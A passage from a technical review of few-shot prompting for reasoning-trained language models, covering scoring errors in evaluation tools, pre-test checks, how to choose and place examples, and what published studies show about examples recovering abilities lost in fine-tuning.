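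The weak baseline is a bigger problem. Every result in the study is below what DeepSeek reports for the same model without examples, so with a sound prompt, the best number of examples might be zero. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that few-shot prompting consistently lowers the performance of the full R1 model, and recommends a zero-shot prompt that describes the problem and specifies the output format. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) tried zero to five examples on problems combining logic and arithmetic, and found no consistent trend across six models. The AIME results are good evidence that a single example can recover most of the accuracy lost to this particular prompt, but weak evidence that one is the best number for reasoning-trained models in general.

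### A scoring error in common tools

Even with a good prompt, a scoring error can make examples seem necessary. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found such an error in two widely used evaluation tools, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct. On GSM8K, both tools take the last number in a response as its answer. But zero-shot prompts often ask for the answer in a box, and a model may mention another number after it. In one case, the model correctly put 6 in the box, but the program took 12 as the answer.

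They changed the program to read the number in the box. These are the results for Qwen2.5-72B, in percent:

| Test and prompt | Instruction-tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, zero-shot, original scoring | 91.58 | 84.69 |
| GSM8K, zero-shot, corrected scoring | 95.83 | 90.27 |
| GSM8K, eight examples | 95.75 | 90.52 |
| MATH, zero-shot | 81.64 | 70.60 |
| MATH, eight examples | 81.30 | 75.82 |

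With the original scoring, eight examples seemed to improve the instruction-tuned model's GSM8K score by more than four points. That gap is about 56 of the 1,319 test problems, and it came from correct zero-shot answers that the scoring program had marked wrong. With corrected scoring, the zero-shot prompt was ahead by one problem. The examples had mostly taught the model to end with "So the answer is" and a number, a format the program could read.

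To test this explanation, Cheng and colleagues replaced parts of the examples with "xxx" while keeping the original scoring. Scores fell as they replaced more, but examples that kept only the words "So the answer is" still helped. When they replaced those words too, scores returned to about the zero-shot level.

Correcting the scoring didn't remove every benefit of examples. The base model still gained five points on MATH, and some weaker instruction-tuned models, including Llama-3.2-1B and the older Llama-2-7B, also improved substantially. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to better reasoning and conclude that examples help weak models but not strong ones. But they define a strong model as one that does better without examples, which makes part of that conclusion true by definition. Correcting the scoring also doesn't rule out other faults, such as responses that never attempt the question.

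They checked for cut-off responses and found that a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off no more than two in each GSM8K condition they reviewed. But these were instruction-tuned models with fairly short solutions, and reasoning-trained models often need far more tokens.

As when measuring forgetting, a tester has to count both the problems a model gains with examples and the ones it loses. Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same GSM8K accuracy with and without eight examples. It got 91 problems wrong in both conditions, another 92 only without examples, and another 91 only with them. A tester who looked only at the zero-shot failures would see about half of them "recover", although the model's overall ability had not improved.

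Few-shot scores can be faulty too. On logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance exam, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fell from 83.73% without examples to 8.63% with them. Guessing among the five options would score about 20%, so many responses probably contained no usable answer. Cheng and colleagues report that examples led to repetitive or illogical output on this test. A tester who saw only the scores might conclude that the model could not recover an ability, when the examples had disrupted its responses.

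### When the parent is a base model

When the parent is a base model, its score can be misleading even if the program reads every answer correctly. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that a base model's output may not be an attempt to answer the question, because the model is trained to produce likely text rather than correct answers. Even good textbooks contain wrong answers, with explanations of the mistakes. A base model could therefore continue a multiple-choice question with "C. The answer is incorrect because…", and a program that reads only the letter would record C as the model's answer.

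To illustrate the argument, they tested 13 base models on 7,600 pairs of simple logic prompts. One prompt in each pair allowed a valid conclusion. For example, "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," leads to "Sam made dinner." The other prompt replaced the second sentence with "Sam made dinner," which suggests the invalid conclusion "Ann had lunch." Most of the models usually completed both kinds of prompt this way. A simple text pattern explains both completions: pick the name that has appeared only once, then copy the words that followed it.

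This experiment is limited because the prompts didn't ask a question or request a valid conclusion, and Chan and colleagues didn't run instruction-tuned models on them for comparison. The argument also can't apply equally to every test. Qwen2.5-72B, a base model, solves 90% of GSM8K problems, so it must be attempting nearly all of them. A high score from a base model is therefore good evidence of ability, but a low score could mean that the model failed or that it never tried.

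One objection to their position is that developers now mix instruction data into pretraining, which blurs the line between base and instruction-tuned models. Chan and colleagues reply that pretraining still doesn't filter out faulty reasoning, whereas instruction tuning selects for good answers. Another objection is that researchers can steer base models into following instructions at test time. Chan and colleagues accept this, but say researchers still have to show that such steering has controlled the problem. Solved examples are one possible but imperfect control, because a model may only be imitating their format or the frequency of their labels.

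If the parent's zero-shot score is too low, it can hide a real loss or even make it look like a gain. It can also hide a real recovery, because examples may raise the parent's score a lot simply by getting it to answer, and evidence of suppression depends on the trained model gaining more from examples than its parent does. Chan and colleagues recommend that researchers study instruction-tuned models instead. A recovery test still needs the true parent, so the tester has to read the parent's responses and report how many attempt the task.

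### Checks before adding examples

These checks are easiest in the following order, because an early fault can cause later ones. For example, a wrong chat template can make the model generate text endlessly, leaving no answer for the program to read.

1. **Chat template.** Print the exact text that the model receives and compare it with the developer's template. Count the responses with a missing or empty thinking block. If there are many, start the response with the marker that opens the block and run the test again. A base parent may have no chat template, in which case a plain question-and-answer prompt is reasonable, but the report of the test should say so.

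2. **Token limit.** Count the responses that end without a final answer, separately for each prompt, because examples often make responses shorter. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) distinguishes responses that reach the limit from those in which the model stops early, before closing its thinking block. A higher limit can help only with the first kind. Neither kind shows that the reasoning itself was wrong.

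3. **Answer extraction.** Read a sample of the responses that the program marked wrong, both with and without examples. Look for correct answers that it missed, and treat any multiple-choice score well below chance as a warning. On an instruction-following test, make sure that the program checks only the text after the thinking block. Otherwise a response that keeps to a 100-word limit could fail because of the thousands of words of reasoning before it.

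4. **A second grader.** Score the same responses with another program, or with a language model as judge, and read the cases where the two disagree. Cheng and colleagues found a response of "100 cents" marked wrong because the reference answer was "1 dollar". DeepSeek's mathematics grader rounds numbers and uses algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, so it would accept some answers that a simple text comparison would reject.

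5. **Published scores.** Try to reproduce at least one of the developer's zero-shot scores, with the same test items and settings. For DeepSeek's distilled models, NVIDIA's *deepseek r1 distill qwen 7b* page lists the recommended settings. They include a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, which adds some randomness to the choice of tokens, no system prompt, and an average over several runs. DeepSeek published no IFEval scores for these models in *DeepSeek-R1*, but a tester can check the setup on MATH-500 before using it for IFEval. A large unexplained gap is a reason to stop and find the fault.

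6. **A format-only prompt.** Tell the model how to present its answer, and ask it to reason if the examples would prompt it to, but include no solved examples. Suppose the parent scores 70%, the trained model scores 40% zero-shot, and examples raise this to 60%. If the format-only prompt already reaches 55%, only the last 5 points need the examples. On a test such as IFEval, where following format instructions is the skill in question, this prompt should say only where the answer goes. If it also explains how to meet the word limit, it helps with the task itself and is no longer a check on the test.

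## Choosing and placing the examples

Suppose a reasoning-trained model keeps exceeding word limits that its parent model stayed within. An example for the prompt might pair the request "Describe a lighthouse in at most 15 words" with the answer "A tall coastal tower whose lamp warns ships away from rocks after dark." A tester could show only that answer, or precede it with reasoning that drafts the sentence and counts its words. The tester must also decide who writes the example, how closely it resembles the test questions and where in the prompt it goes.

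The evidence on how to choose and place examples is indirect. It comes from studies of prompting in general and of reasoning-trained models on tasks that need reasoning, not from attempts to recover an ability that reasoning training had weakened.

### Long worked examples

*From Harm to Help* tested whether good worked examples help reasoning-trained models, using three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek's 7- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models. The questions came from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, a retrieval program searched OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of about 114,000 problems with reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1, and added the most similar problems and their full solutions to the prompt.

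All five models did worse with examples than without, and the losses grew with the number of examples. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, the losses were 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three.

An unfamiliar style can't explain the distilled models' losses, because these models had learned to reason by imitating R1's traces. Some of the decline with three examples may come from responses that ran out of tokens. The average trace in the AIME examples had 6,142 tokens, so a whole example took up about 7,000. Three examples would fill about 21,000 of the 32,000 tokens that the study allowed in total, leaving about 11,000 for the model's own work on a competition problem. Running out is less likely with one example, which leaves about 25,000.

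The paper looks for the cause in the two stages of a response. Let x be the question, z the reasoning, y the answer and D the set of examples. Then

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) · p(y | x, z, D)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes the reasoning z, given the question and the examples. The second is the probability that it then gives the answer y, with the examples still in the prompt. Examples can lead the model to a wrong method while it reasons, or distract it when it turns its reasoning into an answer.

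The paper describes two kinds of failure. In the first, the model copies from a problem that only looks similar. In one retrieved example, the task was to make two four-digit numbers from the digits 1–8 with the smallest possible difference. The solution split the digits into two groups that each add up to around 18. The test problem was about eight-digit numbers that use each of the same digits once and are divisible by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions add up to 18, as do those in even positions. According to the paper, it copied this from the example and ignored the conditions for divisibility by 22, which are an even last digit and a difference between the two sums that is a multiple of 11.

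But the conclusion is correct. The eight digits add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums has to be even as well as a multiple of 11, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10, so both sums must be 18. The model may still have taken the number from the example, or failed to account for the last digit, but the overlap doesn't prove that copying caused an error. Before calling a step copied, a tester has to check whether it follows from the question itself.

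In the second kind of failure, the example contains a useful strategy that the model doesn't transfer. One example turned a rule about neighbours into a list of forbidden pairs, such as A–B and B–C. The test problem was to count the ways eight people can choose from 16 chairs in a row so that nobody sits next to two others. The same strategy would forbid any three occupied chairs in a row, but the model forbade any two in a row, which allows only 9 arrangements instead of the correct 2,907. This is a clearer error than the one with the digits, but both are individual cases, and the paper doesn't count how often either kind occurs.

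### Removing the examples before the answer

A simple remedy is two-step inference. The model first writes its reasoning with the example in the prompt, then answers from only the question and that reasoning. This replaces p(y | x, z, D) with p(y | x, z) but leaves the first factor unchanged. *From Harm to Help* tested this on the 7-billion-weight distilled model and Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary one-example prompting but still lower than with no example, so at least some of the harm probably occurs during the reasoning.

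The paper's main method, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), also changes how the model reasons. The model compares the example question with the new one and notes which methods from the example's solution might transfer. It then solves the new problem with those notes but without seeing the solution. A longer version, I2S+, adds up to three rounds in which the model suggests checks on its reasoning, reviews them and revises. These are the AIME 2025 results in percent, next to a vote among several zero-shot attempts:

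| Model | Zero-shot | I2S | Vote of 3 | I2S+ | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |

I2S+ gained 6.7 to 10 points over zero-shot prompting. The paper's introduction gives 12 points for the 7-billion-weight model, but its results table shows 9.3. On GPQA, I2S+ gained 3 to 4 points. I2S also raised the AIME score of GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, from 34% to 48%. Results on open-ended general questions were less consistent. I2S+ raised the 14-billion-weight model's score from 57.7% to 68.4% but lowered the 7-billion-weight model's score from 51.3% to 49.3%.

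The votes are the more informative comparison because I2S also gives the model several passes at each question. By the paper's count, I2S uses about as many passes as a vote of three, and I2S+ about as many as a vote of 32. I2S scored only 1 to 3 points higher than the vote of three on AIME, and I2S+ scored 1 to 2 points lower than the vote of 32. Much of the gain may therefore come from extra computation rather than the examples, which makes I2S a poor tool for testing what the examples themselves recover.

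Worked examples don't always hurt reasoning-trained models. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved at mathematics when the prompt contained the dataset's own solutions. Those examples weren't R1's traces, and in the main experiments they weren't selected for similarity to the question. Length and misleading similarity may therefore hurt performance more than the presence of reasoning does.

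### When reasoning separates the examples from the answer

Examples that show only answers are much shorter, but the model's own reasoning still comes between them and its answer. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, studied this on nine sets of pattern tasks with a total of 8,594 questions. A typical prompt shows a few lists of numbers and what a hidden rule turns each one into, then asks for the result for a new list. The two conditions differed only in whether the model answered immediately or reasoned first. The examples were the same in both and never contained reasoning.

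Across 16 models not trained for long reasoning, immediate answers were 5.1 percentage points more accurate on average. On two test sets where the researchers could vary the number of examples from 3 to 15, the gap widened as they added more.

To test whether the distance between the examples and the answer was the cause, they had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler grew from about 150 to 1,200 tokens. They also moved the model's reasoning before the examples, so that the answer directly followed the examples. This improved accuracy considerably, though answering immediately without reasoning was still better. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because on two test sets the filler lowered accuracy less than real reasoning did.

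The rest of the harm seems to come from reasoning that infers the wrong rule. In one task, the rule was to keep everything after the first 0 in a list. Llama-3.1-405B described a different rule and wrote a program for it that would have returned 89, 21, 53, 40, but its final answer of 53, 40, 93 was correct. The model had apparently picked up the pattern from the examples without being able to state it. On MiniSCAN, which uses an invented language, models correctly inferred and applied the rules on only 5.3% of questions, but gave the right answer after reasoning on 16.7%.

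Zheng and colleagues also ran three reasoning-trained models on three of the test sets. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, almost the same as the 26.5% that DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, scored when it answered immediately. R1 did better on visual puzzles converted to symbols, and V3 did better on translating sentences into logical forms. QwQ-32B averaged only 13.5%. The study didn't test any reasoning-trained model with its reasoning turned off, so it can't show whether reasoning kept these models from using the examples.

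More recent models can use answer-only examples without much reasoning. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) gave three closed models 0, 2, 8 or 32 examples of a pattern task, with reasoning off or low and responses limited to 16 tokens. All three improved substantially, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32 examples. A recovery test would therefore benefit from running the same examples twice, once with normal thinking and once with the thinking block closed. If the examples help only when the block is closed, the model can use them, but its reasoning interferes.

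### Examples that don't match the training

A model may also fail to use answer-only examples because its training led it to rely on worked ones. Kothapalli, Fatahibaarzi and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not to Think*, demonstrated this in small models trained from scratch on artificial few-shot prompts. Each prompt had its own hidden rule, which turned four input symbols into three intermediate symbols and then an answer. Worked examples included the intermediate symbols, which answer-only examples omitted.

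The researchers controlled the mix with a single number, α. In the j-th of T training prompts, each example was a worked one with probability

r = (j/T)^α

They then shuffled the prompts, so the share of worked examples didn't rise or fall during training. At α = 0 every example is worked. Across the training set the average share is about 1/(α + 1), so at α = 2 about a third of the examples are worked.

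At test time, each prompt had 39 examples of a new rule, and the model had to write intermediate steps before its answer. Training only on worked examples had made the largest model dependent on them. It scored about 93% when all 39 examples were worked and 18% when none were, while a model of the same size trained on the α = 2 mixture scored about 78% with no worked examples.

The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts about rules for transforming random words. When the test prompts contained no worked examples, training on the α = 2 mixture gave more than twice the accuracy of training on worked examples alone.

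This is only an analogy for reasoning training, which usually presents one problem at a time instead of prompts full of examples. If a model fails with answer-only examples, the analogy is still a reason to try a second set, with a few lines of reasoning in each, before concluding that the ability is gone.

Kothapalli and colleagues also tested eight models on the word task without fine-tuning them, including two of DeepSeek's distilled models. All eight scored zero, whatever the mix of worked and plain examples. But the models had at most 1,000 tokens for thinking and answering, and the distilled models often need far more, so examples might still be able to teach such a rule to a reasoning-trained model.

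### Who should write the examples

The parent model is an attractive source of examples because its answers show the behaviour the tester hopes to recover, probably in a style close to the trained model's own. *From Harm to Help* shows that a familiar style isn't enough, since R1's traces hurt models that had learned from R1. But a model's own wording may still have advantages over a person's.

Some evidence for this comes from fine-tuning. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that correct solutions written by people were less useful for training than solutions written by a language model. When a larger Gemma model paraphrased the human solutions, they became the best training data in the comparison for Gemma-2-9B. But the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the base model, so the match in style may not fully explain the improvement. For prompting, Chung and colleagues found that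 models did better with their own solutions than with the dataset's or a stronger model's, but the prompts in their tests were much longer.

If the examples include reasoning, someone has to read the reasoning as well as check the final answer. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) found that model-written examples selected only for their correct answers can contain unreliable reasoning that misleads the model. Answer-only examples are easier to check, and a program can check for a word limit or a required phrase.

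Using the parent's answers as examples may bias the comparison between the two models. If models benefit most from their own text, the parent may gain more from these examples than the trained model. Evidence of suppression requires the trained model to gain more, so this bias would make a recovery harder to detect but wouldn't create a false one. Examples written by a person can serve as a check. The parent's text shouldn't go at the start of the trained model's response, because the trained model would then be continuing the parent's answer, which is a different remedy from few-shot examples.

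### Similar or varied problems

Whether examples should resemble the test question depends on whether similar questions have similar solutions. Chung and colleagues compared examples whose questions most and least resembled each test question. On BANKING77, where the task is to sort bank customers' requests into 77 categories, similar requests often belong in the same category, and the most similar examples worked better. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, the most similar examples did worse than both the least similar ones and an unselected set. Two similar geometry problems, for instance, may need different methods.

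*On Theoretical Interpretations of Concept-Based In-Context Learning* (2025) makes a stronger case for choosing examples by similarity. The five examples closest to each question, by the paper's own mathematical measure, gave higher accuracy than random examples from the same task, including for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models. A better measure of similarity may therefore avoid some of the misleading matches that comparing wording produces.

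For a recovery test, the examples should require the same skill as the test questions but have different content. If the test asks for at most 50 words about volcanoes, an example about lighthouses can show how to keep to a word limit, but its text is useless as an answer. A fixed set of examples is also safer than retrieving new ones for each question, because retrieval can turn up a near-duplicate of the test question, and the model could then score by copying its answer.

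### Where the examples should go

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved the same five examples between four positions and tested ten instruction-tuned models. These are the average scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects:

| Position of the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 33.6% |
| Start of the system prompt | 68.9% |
| End of the system prompt | 69.5% |
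| Start of the user's message, before the question | 68.7% |
| End of the user's message, after the question | 45.2% |

Across the study's eight tasks, examples placed early in the prompt did best on average. But Cobbina and Zhou found no position that was best for every model and task, and they recommend testing the placement instead of relying on a default. On MMLU, the three positions before the question didn't differ significantly, and only the position after it was clearly worse. On GSM8K, however, Llama-3-70B did much better with the examples after the question than at the start of the system prompt. The zero-shot average is suspiciously low, given that guessing would score 25% and some of the models had 70 billion weights or more, so the examples probably helped mostly by showing how to present an answer.

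Examples can also go in earlier turns of the conversation, as if the model had already answered those questions. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared small models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points zero-shot but trailed it by 16.6 points when both models saw the same two examples before each question in the same message. Moving the examples into earlier turns removed the drop in the Llama model's score. A tester who tried only the first format might have concluded that examples harm this model.

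According to NVIDIA's page for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled reasoning model, users should avoid adding a system prompt, which rules out two of the positions in the table for that model. Some chat templates for reasoning-trained models also delete the thinking block from earlier turns, so worked examples can lose their reasoning before they reach the model. Printing the full prompt will show whether this has happened.

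### A default prompt and the signs of copying

A reasonable starting point is a small, fixed set of answer-only examples with varied content, taken from the parent model's correct responses. The examples should go in earlier turns if the chat template allows it, and otherwise in the user's message before the question. One set may be unusually good or bad, so the tester should repeat the test with a second. If answer-only examples don't help, the tester should then try short worked examples.

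The set should also make copying easy to spot. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a test in which copying and following the rule lead to different answers. The prompt defines word endings: "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It shows that one big "zud" is "zud-or-um" and asks for many big "wugs". The rule gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings from the closest example gives "wug-or-um". If p_c is the probability the model assigns to the copied answer and p_r the probability of the correct one, its preference for copying is

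P(copy) = p_c / (p_c + p_r)

Of the 17 models tested, six had a value of at least 0.70 and eight of at most 0.30. A model's size did not reliably predict whether it copied or followed the rule, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the rule.

The same idea works for instructions. Suppose the instruction in every example is to end with "Safe travels" and the instruction in the test question is to end with "Good luck". A model that ends its response with "Safe travels" has copied the examples instead of following the instruction.

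Other signs are less obvious:

- **Accuracy depends on which answers the examples contain.** *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a study of rule learning in text games, compares a model's success with what it would achieve by guessing among the items already shown. If the correct answer is one of four different example answers in 40% of prompts, this kind of guessing succeeds 10% of the time. A score that rises and falls with this baseline suggests copying.

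- **Responses have the same length as the examples.** *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) treats length as an incidental pattern that models can pick up from examples. If every example is short, a model can meet a word limit without having read it. At least one example should therefore ask for a long answer.

- **The answer changes when only the examples change.** The tester can replace the examples with others that show the same skill but have different answers. If a response switches to a detail from the new examples, and nothing in the question calls for that detail, the model is probably copying.

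## What tests of few-shot recovery have found

The recovery ratio is the share of the gap between a fine-tuned model and its parent that examples close. For k examples it is

R = (Fₖ − F₀) / (P₀ − F₀)

where F is the fine-tuned model's score, P is the parent's score, and the subscript is the number of examples in the prompt. If the parent scores 70% and the fine-tuned model 50%, and four examples raise the fine-tuned model to 65%, the ratio is 15/20, or 0.75.

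This figure is misleading if the examples also help the parent. Suppose the same four examples raise the parent from 70% to 85% and the fine-tuned model from 50% to 65%. Both models gain 15 points and the gap between them stays at 20, so this is no evidence that the examples restored an ability that training had weakened. Replacing the parent's 70% with 85% in the denominator lowers the ratio to 15/35, or 0.43, which still looks like a partial recovery. Comparing the gap between the models with and without examples avoids this mistake.

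Unequal familiarity with a test can also produce a large gap in scores by itself. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model on reasoning tests. The gap almost vanished after a round of reinforcement learning at test time, which was meant to make up for the base model's unfamiliarity with the tasks.

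Few studies report scores with and without few-shot examples for a model both before and after training. The most complete set of scores is for instruction tuning, not reasoning training. The studies that give examples to reasoning-trained models don't report a score for the exact model they were trained from.

### An apparent full recovery in school mathematics

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, by Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, compares eight instruction-tuned models with their base versions on GSM8K. Each model answered the problems with no examples and with eight worked examples. The score is pass@20, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 20 attempts. The ratios in the last column are calculated from the published scores.

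| Model | Tuned, 0 examples | Tuned, 8 | Base, 0 | Base, 8 | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 84.84 | 85.82 | 86.50 | 83.25 | 0.59 |
| SmolLM-3B | 72.02 | 90.07 | 86.50 | 93.25 | 1.25 |
| Llama-3B | 61.86 | 81.27 | 56.71 | 73.92 | −3.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.93 | 96.06 | 97.65 | 92.95 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.02 | 97.42 | 97.72 | 96.21 | 0.99 |
| Llama3-70B | 58.15 | 91.51 | 90.82 | 95.37 | 1.02 |
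| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.90 | 95.83 | 96.59 | 97.12 | 0.97 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.63 | 95.83 | 98.86 | 97.88 | 0.90 |

For Llama3-70B, examples raised the tuned model's score by 33.36 points, or 1.02 times its original 32.67-point gap with the base model. The base model gained only 4.6 points from examples. The tuned model's gain was 0.90 times the original distance between its score and the base model's eight-example score. With examples, the gap between the two models shrank to 3.9 points. On these numbers alone, the examples recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

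The ratio is useless in two rows. The tuned Llama-3B was already ahead of its base model without examples, so there was no loss to recover and the negative ratio means nothing. Qwen3-0.6B trailed its base model by 1.66 points, or 22 of the 1,319 problems. Its ratio of 0.59 comes from a gain of 13 problems, which could easily be noise.

The larger problem is that the tuned models' zero-shot scores look too low. Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion weights, solved 67.6% of these school word problems in 20 attempts, while Qwen3-0.6B solved 84.8%. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) lists a GSM8K score of 94.1% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is either the tuned Llama3-70B or a closely related model. Something in the zero-shot test probably made the larger models score below their actual ability.

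One possible explanation is that the base and tuned models produced their 20 attempts differently. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues used chain-of-thought decoding, which starts one response from each of the 20 most probable first tokens and then always picks the most probable next token. For the tuned models, they sampled 20 responses at a temperature of 0.05, so low that most of the responses would have been nearly identical. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts, but only a 10% chance if all 20 attempts are identical.

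The first few tokens of a response may have a large effect on how well a model reasons. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model can nearly match its reinforcement-trained version at reasoning when researchers choose only the first two tokens of each response. A method that tries 20 different openings therefore has a good chance of finding a useful one.

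Unequal decoding can explain why the base models looked so strong, but not why the tuned models improved by up to 33 points with examples, unless their sampling also changed. Answer format is a more likely reason for the improvement. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into a JSON object, a structured format that programs can read, while the base models could write freely and a small helper model picked out their answers. Eight examples may have helped the tuned models mainly by showing them how to present a solution. Giving the tuned models the same helper would have tested this.

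In the same study, the measured gap depended heavily on the grading program. On MATH-500, the tuned Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below its base version with a standard grader, but only 0.8 points below with another program, Math-Verify. For Qwen3-8B, the gap fell from 12.4 points to zero. When the researchers checked responses by hand, they found that Math-Verify had rejected a correct fraction because the model used a different typesetting command for it, and that both programs had rejected the answer "C" where the reference was "(C)". If examples raised the tuned Qwen3-14B's score by four points, the recovery ratio would be 0.37 using the standard grader's gap and 5 using Math-Verify's.

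A second task, medical calculation, could have been used to check the GSM8K result, but the published tables appear to contain copying errors. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama-3B have identical zero-shot scores in six of seven categories. The one-shot scores for the base Qwen3-0.6B are identical to the zero-shot scores for the base Qwen3-8B in every category.

Munjal and colleagues interpret the GSM8K result as a sign that tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns instead of "intrinsic reasoning". They also suggest, more cautiously, that instruction tuning may change what it takes to bring reasoning out, and they make no causal claim about the tuning. The more cautious suggestion fits the data better. A model that solves 91.5% of the problems when given examples clearly hasn't lost the ability to do school mathematics, but the study doesn't establish that it had trouble with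 an ordinary zero-shot prompt.

The Qwen3 rows may also reflect reasoning training. *TRACE* (2026) describes Qwen3 as a series with "thinking" and "non-thinking" modes, so the tuned versions had probably received reasoning training as well as instruction tuning. The study doesn't separate the effects of the two.

### Corrected mistakes as examples

*When Thinking Fails* is the closest published test of the claim because it tried few-shot examples on reasoning-trained models and on a skill they seem to have lost. Li and colleagues read responses to all 541 IFEval prompts and picked typical cases in which reasoning had led a model to break a rule. They corrected four of these by hand and used them as examples, each with an instruction, reasoning and an answer.

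In one of the four examples, the model must write a hotel advertisement without commas and repeat the whole request first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had repeated all of it, including a sentence with a comma, which broke the no-comma rule. The corrected answer leaves that sentence out.

The table shows some of the IFEval results as the percentage of constraints satisfied. The reasoning prompt was an instruction to think step by step, and the last column shows results with the four examples added to that prompt.

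| Model | Plain prompt | Reasoning prompt | With four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 16.8 | 13.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 35.9 | 31.6 | 20.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.9 | 25.1 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 49.0 | 40.7 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 |

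The smallest distilled model had the most promising result. With few-shot examples, it scored 8.3 points higher than with the reasoning prompt and 5.2 points higher than with the plain one, while Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost 11.5 points with the same examples. The pattern was similar on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions that combine several constraints, some of which count only if an earlier one is met. With three examples, the distilled model rose from about 16.6% to 24.1%, and the instruction-tuned model fell from 38.8% to 38.1%.

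The recovery ratio here depends on which of the instruction-tuned model's scores is used as the parent's. The ratio is 0.37 with its plain score of 35.9%, 0.46 with its reasoning-prompt score, and 1.30 with its score after four examples. The last ratio is so high because the examples lowered that model's score so much.

None of these ratios is valid, because the distilled models were built from Qwen2.5-Math models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, also reports this. Li and colleagues give no scores for those Qwen2.5-Math models, so the size of any loss is unknown.

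The 7-billion-parameter model's results give little support to the idea that few-shot examples recover a suppressed ability. The model gained 5.0 points, slightly less than the 5.7 points Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained. Its gain is also less than two standard errors if each of the 541 prompts counts as one item and the two runs are independent. At most, the examples offset the harm done by telling the model to think aloud.

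The scoring may also have distorted the results. Li and colleagues write that they assessed models on their answers, but one of their printed cases contradicts this. The prompt asked for a haiku in Italian without commas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's haiku had none, but the response failed the comma rule because its reasoning contained some. If this happened often, models that imitated the examples could have scored higher just by writing less reasoning, since three of the four examples contain only a few short lines of it. The study also ran every model at a temperature of 0, which makes DeepSeek's distilled models more likely to get stuck repeating themselves, and the examples may have reduced this repetition.

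Copying from the examples can't account for much of the gain. The four examples came from IFEval's own prompts, but even perfect scores on them would add only 0.7 points.

The losses are harder to explain. Six of the 13 models in the IFEval table, including all four Llama models, lost more than 11 points when they saw the examples. Li and colleagues suggest that the method's gains were modest because there was room for too few examples and because the examples came from the outputs of certain models, which may have introduced bias. A shortage of examples could explain a small gain but not a fall from 77.3% to 44.5%. The prompt put the examples after the instruction, which was the worst position in Cobbina and Zhou's test on MMLU, but Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rose from 60.2% to 66.8% on ComplexBench with the same layout. This suggests that the problem lay in the four IFEval examples themselves.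 Testing a second set of examples would have shown whether the distilled models' gains also depended on this particular set.

### Examples that steady long reasoning

Examples clearly helped reasoning models in another experiment, though there the models had done worse because they thought for longer, not because of their training. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked nine reasoning models to predict students' grades on a scale from 0 to 10. Each prompt described a student's daily hours of study, sleep and exercise, their stress level and similar details. The data were real, and study time was by far the best predictor of the grade, with a correlation of 0.73.

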